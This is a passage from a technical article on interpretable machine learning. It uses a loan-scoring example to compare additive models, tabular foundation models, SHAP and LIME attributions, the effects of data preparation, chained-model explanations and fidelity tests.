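| Income and debt match (both or neither) | 3.75 | −3.75 |

For the refused applicant, the sum is 36.25 + 13.75 + 11.25 + 5 + 3.75 = 70. The EBM gives the same score as model A in every case, but its terms differ. Model A gives low income 20 points and the combination 15, while the EBM's income term rises by 27.5 points because it includes half of the combination's 15. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data determine only the sum, so an analyst can always add a constant to one term and subtract it from another. Requiring every term to average zero, as in the table, fixes these constants by convention.

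Correlated features cause a problem that no convention can solve. In the loan population, income and debt always match. If the EBM trains on that population, each step for income removes a little of the error, the next step for debt removes almost as much, and the two end up with nearly equal terms. The result is close to

risk = 10 + 25I + 25D + 10M

This model differs from both model A and model B, but it scores everyone in the population correctly. No error remains, so the software finds no pair. Its charts would describe the new model exactly but would not reliably show which of the two problems makes people default.

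Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in which three of seven features directly affected the outcome. Additive neural networks that used those three had an average error of 0.528. When one of the three was replaced by a feature that only influenced it, the error was 0.539, and the charts showed a different set of causes. They suggest showing experts several good models instead of one, and they want researchers to be more cautious about calling additive models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use.

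### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her first reason is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which. A narrower explanation can be exactly true, but a user has to verify it. An interpretable model's formula doesn't need that check because it is the calculation itself.

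Rudin also considers cases where people have information that the model doesn't include. Suppose a loan officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Under model A, the officer can subtract 10 points and see that the applicant would still be refused. With an opaque score, the officer can't tell whether or how much the payment counted. Long and secret calculations also hide data errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Typing errors in its long questionnaire have sometimes affected bail decisions.

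The most disputed part of Rudin's argument is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes when the data are a table of meaningful features. Rudin reasons that many models tend to fit such data about equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. In one test, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that organisations offering a black box for such decisions should at least have to report how well an interpretable model performs on the same task.

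Critics reply that an additive model can still be unreadable. An EBM with 50 features and 20 feature pairs has 70 charts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, considers additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and finds that problems with several classes are hard to interpret even with fairly simple models. If a lender sorted applicants into five grades, each of the 50 features could need five curves.

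The word "interpretable" also covers several properties. Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through by hand, models whose parts each have a meaning, and models whose procedure is clear. Model A has all three properties. The EBM with 70 charts has meaningful parts, but few people could work through it by hand. Billa and colleagues count the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcomes of similar past cases, as interpretable because its procedure is clear. They conclude that nobody can compare interpretability fairly across such different models, and measure it only within a family of models, for example by counting the nodes of a tree.

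Readability also depends on the reader. A validator with a week could check 70 charts and might find one in which risk falls as debts rise. A loan officer with ten minutes would not have time to, and an applicant would want only the few largest terms. Somebody therefore still has to select and summarise, which weakens the claim that interpretable models explain themselves. Their main advantage is still that the summary starts from the numbers the model added up instead of estimates of them.

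### Additive models against boosted trees

For many years the most accurate models for tables were large collections of decision trees, especially boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree collections with deep networks on 45 datasets and found that the trees were more accurate even after careful tuning. Tables often contain useless columns and sudden jumps, both of which trees handle well. In *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, trees no longer led. Two neural networks ranked just above LightGBM among the models trained separately on each dataset.

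This history helped the case for interpretable models, because the deepest models were not the best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites encouraging older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each added complication.

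An EBM learns in much the same way as boosted trees, except that each of its trees uses only one feature or one pair of features. The difference in accuracy between the two is therefore a rough measure of the accuracy lost to additivity. Kübler's popular introduction, *The Explainable Boosting Machine* (2021), claims that nothing is lost, describing the EBM as "as accurate as gradient boosting, as interpretable as linear regression". *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), the best-known test of such claims, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, 20 datasets are a fairly small sample, and the study appeared before the strongest of the newer models.

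Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close, and the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Plain linear models ranked last. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because favoring short formulas kept it from using the extra detail.

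The other 79 datasets had yes/no outcomes, like loan default. The EBM had a slight lead, a simple probability method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. The team also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how far the classes overlap, to predict which method would do better. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for yes/no ones, so a lender would have to try several methods. The study is good evidence for choosing an EBM over a linear model, but it compared interpretable models only with each other, so it cannot show how much accuracy a lender gives up by refusing to use an opaque one.

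### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, mostly on millions of invented tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how software generates these tables. The software draws a random diagram of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and picks some of the results as features and one as the outcome to predict. The network learns to fill in missing outcomes from the rows where the outcome is known. A lender can then supply records of its past borrowers and a new applicant, and the model predicts the applicant's outcome without any training on the lender's data.

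Tabular foundation models are hard to explain because they don't produce a formula for the lender's own data. The records of past borrowers are part of each calculation, so adding or deleting some of them can change an applicant's score. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) shows that the models can be simplified with little loss in performance. Replacing half of each network's main blocks with a linear formula led to a median loss of at most 0.002, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the formula connects long lists of internal numbers, so the smaller models are no easier to interpret.

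The first such model, TabPFN, handled only about 1,000 rows, but successors in 2025 accepted up to 500,000. They also became more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets.

By October 2026, the TabArena benchmark ranked 99 entries on 51 datasets, and foundation models held the top 20 places. TabArena uses Elo ratings. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The ratings below come from the full tables that Cheng and colleagues published. Each entry below averages several tuned versions of the model, except for the two foundation models and the random forest.

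| Model | Type | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,561 | 1,571 | 1,688 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest, default settings | Trees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

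The EBM is in 58th place. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several, has a rating of 1,220. The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular would on about 98%. Additivity reduces accuracy less when the outcome is a category. LightGBM's expected share of wins is 66% for classification and 89% for regression (predicting a number).

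Elo ratings count wins but not their size, so a model that is always slightly worse gets a very low rating. TabArena also compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset, which is on average 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's. If an EBM's error were 10%, the best method's would typically be about 8%, a difference that could be worth a lot to a large lender. But LightGBM, which is opaque, has most of the same shortfall, so a lender that chose boosted trees over the EBM would recover only a small part of it.

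Benchmark results may also overstate what a lender would gain. TabArena splits its datasets at random, while a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts outcomes for future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests that split the data by time or by group. The leading foundation model leads LightGBM by 547 points on TabArena (an expected 96% of wins) but by about 280 on BeyondArena (83%). None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is an EBM.

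On some tasks, an interpretable model loses almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. No competitor beat the EBM by more than 0.005, the margin the study had set in advance. The EBM also took only a tenth of a second to generate predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. A lender can run the same comparison on its own data, which would be better evidence than any average.

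### Two attempts to close the gap

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of foundation models and make the last step of the calculation readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) introduce KernelICL. It keeps most of the foundation model TabICL, which converts each row of the table into a list of numbers, but replaces the final layer with a weighted average of known outcomes:

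prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²)

Here h is the list for the new applicant, hᵢ is the list for past borrower i, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If ten borrowers shared the weight equally and seven of them had defaulted, the predicted risk would be 70%. Another version gives equal weight to a fixed number of the nearest borrowers and none to the rest. The researchers measure how many borrowers effectively contribute to a prediction, because nobody can inspect one that depends on thousands of borrowers.

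KernelICL performed about as well as the tabular foundation models available at the time on 55 datasets, but the standard for such models has since risen. The original TabICL now has a classification rating of 1,405 on TabArena, about 100 points above the EBM but more than 500 below the leader.

The method doesn't explain why it treats two people as similar. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that it concentrates the complexity in the step that produces the lists. A loan officer could judge whether the ten borrowers were sensible comparisons, as a doctor might with past patients. The applicant would learn only that the lender had grouped them with people who defaulted. The weights don't show whether debt put them in that group, and the lender could hardly share the other borrowers' files.

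*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL3, which explains each prediction by the contribution of each feature. TICL3 first fits a sparse linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new applicant, it finds the past cases whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the applicant's, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The sum of the two models is a linear formula specific to that applicant, which TICL3 uses to make the prediction. Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

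Across 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL3 trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost in 266. This is a small loss in exchange for a formula that matches the prediction exactly. But Eisenberg and colleagues state that the contributions don't show how the features affected the choice of similar cases or the coefficients.

This omission matters when people want to know what to change. Suppose TICL3 gives high debt a coefficient of 25 points. If the applicant pays off the debt and applies again, the software will select different past cases and fit a new formula, so the score may not fall by 25. Model A uses the same formula for everyone, so applicants can use it to calculate how a change would affect their score.

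Another limit appears in the loan population, where income and debt always match. The penalty that TICL3 uses favours equal coefficients for identical features, so TICL3 would give each about 25 points even if the foundation model had relied on income alone. The explanation would accurately describe the formula that made the decision, but not the foundation model that supplied the predictions.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, a foundation model that computes a contribution for each feature and adds them up to make its prediction. The contributions closely match those of KernelSHAP, and computing them takes 0.06 seconds instead of 610. ShapPFN's accuracy was competitive on standard benchmarks. However, the network that computes the contributions is still opaque, so a reader can see how much a feature such as debt contributed to a prediction but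 not how the network calculated that amount.

### Images and text

Single pixels aren't useful features for interpretable image models, so most designs use an ordinary network to detect meaningful parts and make only the final step readable. In 2019 a team that included Rudin introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built on.

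Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first predict concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those concepts to predict the outcome, such as the bird's species. The best version identified about 80% of the birds, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network. A lender could use the same design to predict concepts such as gambling and overdrafts from scanned bank statements, then feed them into an additive model.

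These models lose little accuracy, but they are only partly interpretable. The network that detects gambling is still opaque, and people have to label the concepts in the training data. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information about things other than the concept, which is a problem for concept vectors too. The comparisons also used ordinary networks of their time, not the best image models of 2026.

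The loss of accuracy is clearer for text. In 2012, a linear model over single words and word pairs, whose coefficients anyone can read, classified about 91% of the reviews in a standard set of film reviews correctly. By 2019, large pretrained language models had reached about 96%, with fewer than half as many errors. A linear model does poorly when a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

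For models that write text, the most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In 2025 its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero, so that people could trace how the models did simple tasks such as closing a quotation with the right mark. They estimated that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. A lender can avoid most of that extra computing by using a language model only to extract facts from documents, such as the number of missed payments, and scoring those facts with an additive model. Staff can then check each extracted fact against the original document.

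## Feature choice, data preparation and chained models

A lender that extracts facts from documents has to decide which facts to extract. People choose a model's features, software prepares them, and some, such as a credit bureau's score, come from another model. The methods described so far take the features as given, so their explanations leave out how the features were chosen and produced.

### Justifying the features

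Analysts usually justify including a feature by ablation, which means removing the feature, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy drops. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) applies ablation to a public dataset of 400 patients. Models that use its 24 medical fields identify the disease with about 99% accuracy. Removing the specific gravity of urine reduced accuracy the most, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, but no single field's effect could be distinguished from the variation between test samples. Removing the kidney, urine and blood measurements together reduced accuracy to 89%. Ablating one feature at a time understates the importance of features that can replace each other, as income and debt can in the loan population.

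A feature can also do well on this test because of leakage, which means it contains information that won't be available when the model is used. Suppose the lender's past records include the number of calls from debt collectors. Borrowers who defaulted received many calls, so the number of calls predicts default very well, and ablation would rank it as the lender's best feature. But the calls came after the default, so the lender won't have that information when it decides on a new application. To catch leakage, someone has to check when each value entered the records.

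The kidney data have a related problem. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from measures of kidney function, so a model given these measures partly repeats the diagnosis. Yang and Zhao attribute the near-perfect results largely to such measures. With only seven fields on demographics, metabolism and other illnesses, accuracy was 84%, compared with 62.5% for guessing that everyone has the disease. A hospital looking for undiagnosed patients before ordering laboratory tests should expect accuracy closer to 84%.

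Missing values can also predict the outcome. Yang and Zhao trained models only on which fields were blank. These models ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 85–88% of the time, perhaps because doctors order different tests for people they suspect are ill. Deleting the incomplete records left an unrepresentative sample of 158 patients, most of them without the disease, although most patients in the full dataset have it. If applicants who leave the income box empty default more often, the lender can use the blank as a feature, or fill in a typical figure and lose that information.

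Data preparation can leak information from the test data into training. If software fills gaps with the average income of all borrowers, including those in the test data, the test cases are no longer entirely new to the pipeline. Automatic feature selection carries a greater risk, because software that uses all the records to pick the best eight of 24 fields has already used the test outcomes. Yang and Zhao fitted every step on training data alone, then repeated the analysis with the preparation fitted on all the records. Mean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Fitting the preparation on training data alone takes little effort and is worth doing, but leaks of this kind can't account for the high scores in this case.

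A lender should also check whether a permitted feature stands in for a protected trait such as race. A simple way is to try to predict the trait from the features. Suppose half the loan population belongs to a protected group, and 80% of its members have low income, compared with 20% of everyone else. Income alone then correctly predicts group membership for 80% of people. Models A and B both refuse 80% of the group and 20% of the others, though neither receives the trait as an input. The check shows that income needs a separate justification, but it can't settle whether the lender may use it, because income might predict repayment equally well inside and outside the group.

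Deleting the protected trait may therefore achieve little. In *End-to-End Explainability of Machine Learning Pipelines with Decision Predicate Graphs*, Arrighi, Da Silva and Barbon Junior created 400 artificial loan applications in which approval depends partly on marital status, a protected trait in US lending law. Approval also depends on the number of children, which averages about 1.2 for married applicants and 0.5 for single ones. A lender that deleted marital status from these data would still have some information about it from the number of children.

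Finally, a feature should mean something to the person reading the explanation. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. In the kidney study it produced 27 mixtures, and the best model that used them was only 0.36 percentage points more accurate than the best model with named fields, a difference well within the variation between test samples. The named fields were the better choice here because a doctor can question a claim about haemoglobin but can do little with one about the fourth mixture.

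### Before or after encoding

Most models need numbers, so software often turns a category into yes/no columns, one for each value, which is called one-hot encoding. An analyst can compute attributions for the separate columns, or treat the encoding and the model as a single function and compute them for the original category. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, an experiment from November 2026, Parv Patel computed attributions for the 12 original features, although the model received 106 columns. If he had used the columns instead, a person's occupation alone would have had 15 attributions.

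An explanation can also credit one fact twice when a categorical feature is split into separate columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe a non-smoker with a low predicted risk of lung cancer. The explanation may credit both the 1 in the non-smoker column and the 0 in the smoker column. The researchers therefore add up the attributions of all the columns that come from one categorical feature.

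Adding up the attributions for a feature's columns keeps the total right, but the sum can differ from what the original feature would have received. Suppose the lender's software splits income into two columns, L for low income and S for sufficient income, which are always opposites. A developer could then write the interaction in model A as 15 × L × (1 − S) × D. Every real applicant keeps the same score, but three columns now share the 15 points, so each gets 5. Income's two columns add up to 30 instead of 27.5, and debt gets 20 instead of 22.5. Some of the coalitions used to calculate these numbers describe a person whose income is both low and sufficient, or neither. LIME can also create impossible applicants if it receives separate columns, because it changes each one independently and may score someone with two occupations.

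Computing attributions before encoding avoids these contradictions, and the explanation can then cover the other preparation steps too. Suppose the applicant left the income box empty and the software filled in a low figure. Attributions computed on the prepared data assign 27.5 points to low income, while those computed on the original data assign them to the empty box. The second explanation is more useful to the applicant, who can fill in the box. A developer who suspects a fault in the encoding may still prefer to see attributions for the separate encoded columns.

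Analysts sometimes group different features as well, such as all the results from one laboratory. Chen and colleagues add up the attributions in each group and rescale the sums if the groups overlap. For the refused applicant, an "affordability" group of income and debt would get 50 points and a "borrowing" group of debt and the missed payment would get 32.5. These add up to 82.5 because debt counts twice, and rescaling them to the true total of 60 gives 36.4 and 23.6. Groups that don't overlap are easier to interpret, since their totals don't depend on how many groups a feature belongs to.

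### What binning does to an attribution

Data preparation often groups numbers into bands, or bins. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and used SHAP to explain its prediction for one person. Age ranked first, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 bands of equal width, replaced each age with the median for its band, and ran SHAP again on the same model. Age fell to fifth, with a weight of 0.37.

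In other tests they retrained the model on banded ages, and age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people. When they retrained it with race recorded as one category against all the others, the average attribution of race fell, whichever category they chose. These results are less surprising, because a model that receives less detail about a trait may really rely on it less. The example with the unchanged model is more troubling for anyone who treats an attribution as a fact about the model alone. A company could prepare its data in ways that make its reliance on a protected trait look small, so Hwang and colleagues want audits to cover data preparation.

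One person's explanation can't show how common such changes are, so Patel compared explanations for 120 people before and after replacing ages with the midpoints of age bands. Patel trained a random forest on older census data and kept it fixed while changing the ages. Patel made six versions of the ages, using three, five or ten bands that were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people.

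Because SHAP and LIME use random sampling, Patel also ran each method several times on the original ages and recorded how much the attribution of age changed between runs. A change after binning counted as large only if it exceeded 95% of these run-to-run changes. By this standard, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's attribution of age while their predicted class stayed the same. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

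"Large" here means large compared with SHAP's noise, which was tiny. The median change was only 0.12 percentage points of predicted probability with ten equally wide bands, and 2.2 points with three. SHAP's median change exceeded its noise in all six versions, but LIME's did so in only two, both with three bands. In the other four, a user comparing two single LIME explanations couldn't have distinguished the effect of binning from chance.

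Feature rankings changed little. The median correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. When SHAP explained the version with three equally wide bands, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people, but the median shift was only 1.5 places. A fall from first to fifth place is therefore possible but probably unusual, at least in data like these. A reader who compares the sizes of the attributions, rather than only the top three features, might still reach a different conclusion.

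Patel also worked out that, in the SHAP comparison, explaining a frozen model with a binning step in front of it is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against background data with rounded ages. For example, suppose a risk score falls by 1 point for every £1,000 of income, and the average income is £30,000. An applicant who earns £12,000 gets 18 points for income. If a binning step replaces each income with the midpoint of its £40,000 band, the model receives £20,000 for this applicant. If the average income is still £30,000 after binning, income now gets 10 points, and the applicant's risk score is 8 points lower. Each attribution is correct for the income the model received.

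The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of describing age differently from the effect of giving the model a different age, as Patel acknowledges. The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, which generates its variations from the original ages. The experiment also covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model. Still, it supports the practical rule that an explanation should state how the pipeline prepared age, because an attribution of age describes it in that prepared form.

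Noise can be far greater than in Patel's experiment. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on unchanged models with fresh samples of 100 background cases. For one person whom a credit model confidently classed as a bad risk, two runs gave entirely different top three features. An analyst who changed the data preparation between two such runs could easily blame the preparation for the difference.

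### Crediting the preparation steps

In *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines*, Geisler and Binnig (2024) try to measure the effect of each preparation step directly. They train a model on several versions of the pipeline and run LIME on each to get a list of feature weights. A step's immediate impact is the change in the weights from adding it to the steps before it. Its leave-out impact is the difference in the weights between the full pipeline and the pipeline without that step. They express both as a share of the change that the whole pipeline makes.

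Suppose the lender's pipeline removes impossible incomes and then rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. For the refused applicant, LIME gives income a weight of 0.2 without preparation, 0.3 after the removal alone and 0.6 after both steps, and the other weights don't change. Rescaling alone leaves the weight at 0.2, because one mistyped income of £90 million makes all the real incomes rescale to nearly zero.

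| Step | Immediate impact | Leave-out impact |
|---|---|---|
| Remove impossible incomes | 0.1 of 0.4, or 25% | 0.4 of 0.4, or 100% |
| Rescale incomes | 0.3 of 0.4, or 75% | 0.3 of 0.4, or 75% |

The removal has a small immediate impact, but its leave-out impact shows that the rescaling depends on it. When several weights change at once, the percentages measure only movement along the direction of the pipeline's overall change. A step that moves the weights at right angles to that direction gets an impact of zero, so a user should also look at the full list of changes.

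Early results on three datasets were sensible. Filling in missing values had no impact where none were missing, and scaling mattered much less for decision trees than for neural networks. But the prototype handles only numerical columns and optional steps. Most models can't use categories without encoding them first, so the method can't yet measure the effect of encoding. Each version of the pipeline also needs a newly trained model, so the impacts include random differences from training and from LIME. Repeated runs like Patel's would show how much of each impact is noise.

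*ShapleyPipe* (Chang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead credits each step with its effect on the model's performance. It averages the gain from a step over many possible pipelines, separately for each position, because order matters. On one medical dataset, the same three steps gave 74.3% accuracy in one order and 71.7% in another. In a small constructed example with 13 possible pipelines, one step has no effect by itself or in second place, but raises the performance score from 0.13 to 0.39 when it comes before either of two other steps. Its credit for first place is the total gain over those two pipelines, 0.52, divided by 13, or 0.04. Its credit for second place is 0.

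ShapleyPipe builds a pipeline by filling each position in turn with the step that has the most credit there. Across 27 datasets, its faster version averaged 84.7% accuracy with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. This was better than the other practical methods but below the 86.2% achieved by trying 10,000 pipelines per dataset. The faster version trained about 2,100 pipelines per dataset and took about 22 minutes.

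A step can change an explanation without affecting performance. Suppose a faulty step overwrites every debt entry with 0, and the lender retrains and gets model B. Everyone's score stays the same, so ShapleyPipe would give the step no credit, but debt's attribution falls to 0. Geisler and Binnig's measures would detect this change in attribution. Developers need the credit ShapleyPipe assigns when they choose steps for accuracy, but anyone who has to justify individual predictions needs to know which steps change the reasons for them.

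A preparation step can also be a model that needs its own explanation. In the artificial loan data, Arrighi and colleagues raised the credit scores of 20 applicants above the normal range. They used an isolation forest, which flags records that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Their explanation of the forest linked high credit scores to removal more strongly than any other condition, which matches the errors they had introduced. Removing the flagged records raised the loan classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.8%, but this is only two more correct decisions in 76 test cases.

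Hasan and Pradhan (2025), in *Explanations for Machine Learning Pipelines under Data Drift*, score how vulnerable each step is to changes in incoming data. When they deleted 10% of the values in a census dataset, filling the gaps with averages scored 7.93 and standardising the columns scored 0.14. The comparison is doubtful because the scores depend partly on the size of the numbers, which standardising reduces.

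### Passing attributions back through a chain of models

Suppose the lender stops recording debt itself and buys a debt score from a credit bureau, which calculates it as follows:

D = 0.6a + 0.4b

Here a is 1 for someone with large card balances, and b is 1 for someone with many open loans. The refused applicant has both, so D is 1, and the reference applicant has neither, so D is 0. An explanation of model A still attributes 22.5 points to the debt score, but the applicant can't tell what produced that score.

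Chen and colleagues developed G-DeepSHAP for such chains. It begins with the last model and works backwards, dividing the points for each intermediate score among the inputs to that score:

points for an input = points for the score × (input's contribution to the score ÷ gap in the score)

The gap between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's is 1 here. Card balances contribute 0.6 of it, so they get 22.5 × 0.6 = 13.5 points. Open loans contribute the other 0.4 and get 9 points. With many reference cases, the method repeats the calculation for each one and averages the results.

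In this example, the method gives the same answer as computing Shapley values for the whole chain at once. Chen and colleagues show that it is exact when every model in the chain is linear, but biased in general. Suppose the bureau's score is 1 only for people with both problems, so D = ab.

| Bureau's formula | Method | Low income | Card balances | Open loans | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
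| 0.6a + 0.4b | G-DeepSHAP | 27.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.6a + 0.4b | Shapley values for the whole chain | 27.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 10 |
| ab | G-DeepSHAP | 27.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 10 |
| ab | Shapley values for the whole chain | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 |

With the formula ab, model A's 15-point interaction occurs only when low income, card balances and open loans are all present, so exact Shapley values give each of them 5 points. G-DeepSHAP first splits the 15 points equally between income and the debt score, then divides the debt score's half between card balances and open loans. Income therefore gets 7.5 points, 2.5 more than under exact Shapley values.

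The method can also miss contributions that cancel out. Suppose the bureau weights card balances and open loans equally, the applicant has only the card balances, and the reference applicant has only the open loans. Both applicants have a debt score of 0.5, so the method has no difference to divide between the inputs and assigns 0 to each. The exact values under model A would be 11.25 for the card balances and −11.25 for the open loans. This can also happen in a chain of linear models, so the exactness result needs an exception.

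Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP on records of home equity credit lines. They simulated three institutions: a fraud-scoring company, a credit-scoring company, and a bank that combined the two scores with its own data to predict good repayment. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the two scores were very important, but an applicant would learn little from that. Tracing the points back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind on payments.

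To check the attributions, the team replaced each applicant's five most important features with average values and measured how the prediction changed. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best general methods, which included KernelSHAP, and ran several orders of magnitude faster. LIME was slower than G-DeepSHAP and did much worse. The test is good evidence that G-DeepSHAP finds influential features, but it doesn't measure how far the attributions are from exact Shapley values.

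The same method can help find faults in data preparation if the analyst treats the error calculation as another step in the chain. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death from health survey data, then converted weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. Among people who died, the attributions for the error revealed the fault because the inflated weights led to many wrong predictions. The fault was hard to see among survivors because the model predicted a lower risk of death at higher weights, so the inflated figures only made its correct predictions more confident.

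KernelSHAP must run the whole chain, which is impossible if the bureau won't share its model. With G-DeepSHAP, the lender explains its own model and sends the bureau the 22.5 points for the debt score. The bureau divides them among its inputs and returns 13.5 and 9. This works only if both companies use the same reference cases. If the bureau compared the applicant with someone who had many open loans, it would find a gap of 0.6, all from card balances, and assign all 22.5 points to them. The total would still be right, so the lender wouldn't notice the mistake.

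The lender also cannot check that the bureau divided the points honestly. The bureau may reveal more than it wants to, because anyone can divide 13.5 by 22.5 to get the weight of 0.6. A real exchange between companies would have to deal with both problems, which a simulation by one team doesn't test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions. They recommend G-DeepSHAP where separate ownership rules those out, as it often does in lending. Their main concern is discrimination, since a bureau's score may depend on features that correlate with race. A lender can't check for such proxies if its explanation gives only "debt score: 22.5 points", but it can start to if the bureau names the features behind the score.

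## Testing whether an explanation holds

A lender has to accept a credit bureau's figure of 13.5 points for card balances without testing it, but it can test explanations of its own model because it can run that model as often as it likes. Most such tests aim to measure fidelity, but the results of some also depend on choices that have little to do with the explanation.

### Removing the most important features

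A deletion test starts with the real case and replaces its features with neutral values one at a time, beginning with the feature the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking matches the model, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature neutral and adds the real values in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Analysts summarise each test by the area under its curve of scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image explanations, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

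For the refused applicant under model A, with the reference applicant supplying the neutral values, the average of the four scores on each curve can stand in for the area:

| Order of features | Scores during deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion average minus deletion average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, payment | 70, 35, 20, 10 | 10, 30, 60, 70 | 8.75 |
| Debt, income, payment | 70, 40, 20, 10 | 10, 25, 60, 70 | 6.25 |
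| Payment, debt, income | 70, 60, 30, 10 | 10, 20, 35, 70 | −8.75 |

The first order, which is also the order of the Shapley values, does best. The test can also expose a false reason. Under model B, Shapley values that condition on known features give debt as many points as income, but deleting debt first leaves the score at 70. Checking that the attributions add up would not reveal this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass that check trivially.

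The deletion test's weakness is that its first step produces a score of 35 for someone with high debt and sufficient income, and nobody in the population has both. As with shuffling, an analyst could avoid imaginary people by drawing only on real people who match the applicant on the remaining features. But removing either income or debt alone would then leave the score at 70, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two features.

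Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a similar trade-off in images between removing information and keeping the image close to real ones. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, replacing the removed pixels with zeros, noise, local averages or other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed with the substitute. None of the existing substitutes they tried met both goals, though one they designed for the particular network did somewhat better.

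They also proved that the problem occurs in linear models. Suppose a model's score is 2a + b, and the case has a = 1 and b = 5. One test sets each feature to zero in turn, which removes 2 points for a and 5 for b, so it favors a method that ranks b first. A second test on the same model and case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature in turn. This changes the score by an average of 1 point for a and 0.5 for b, so the test favors a method that ranks a first.

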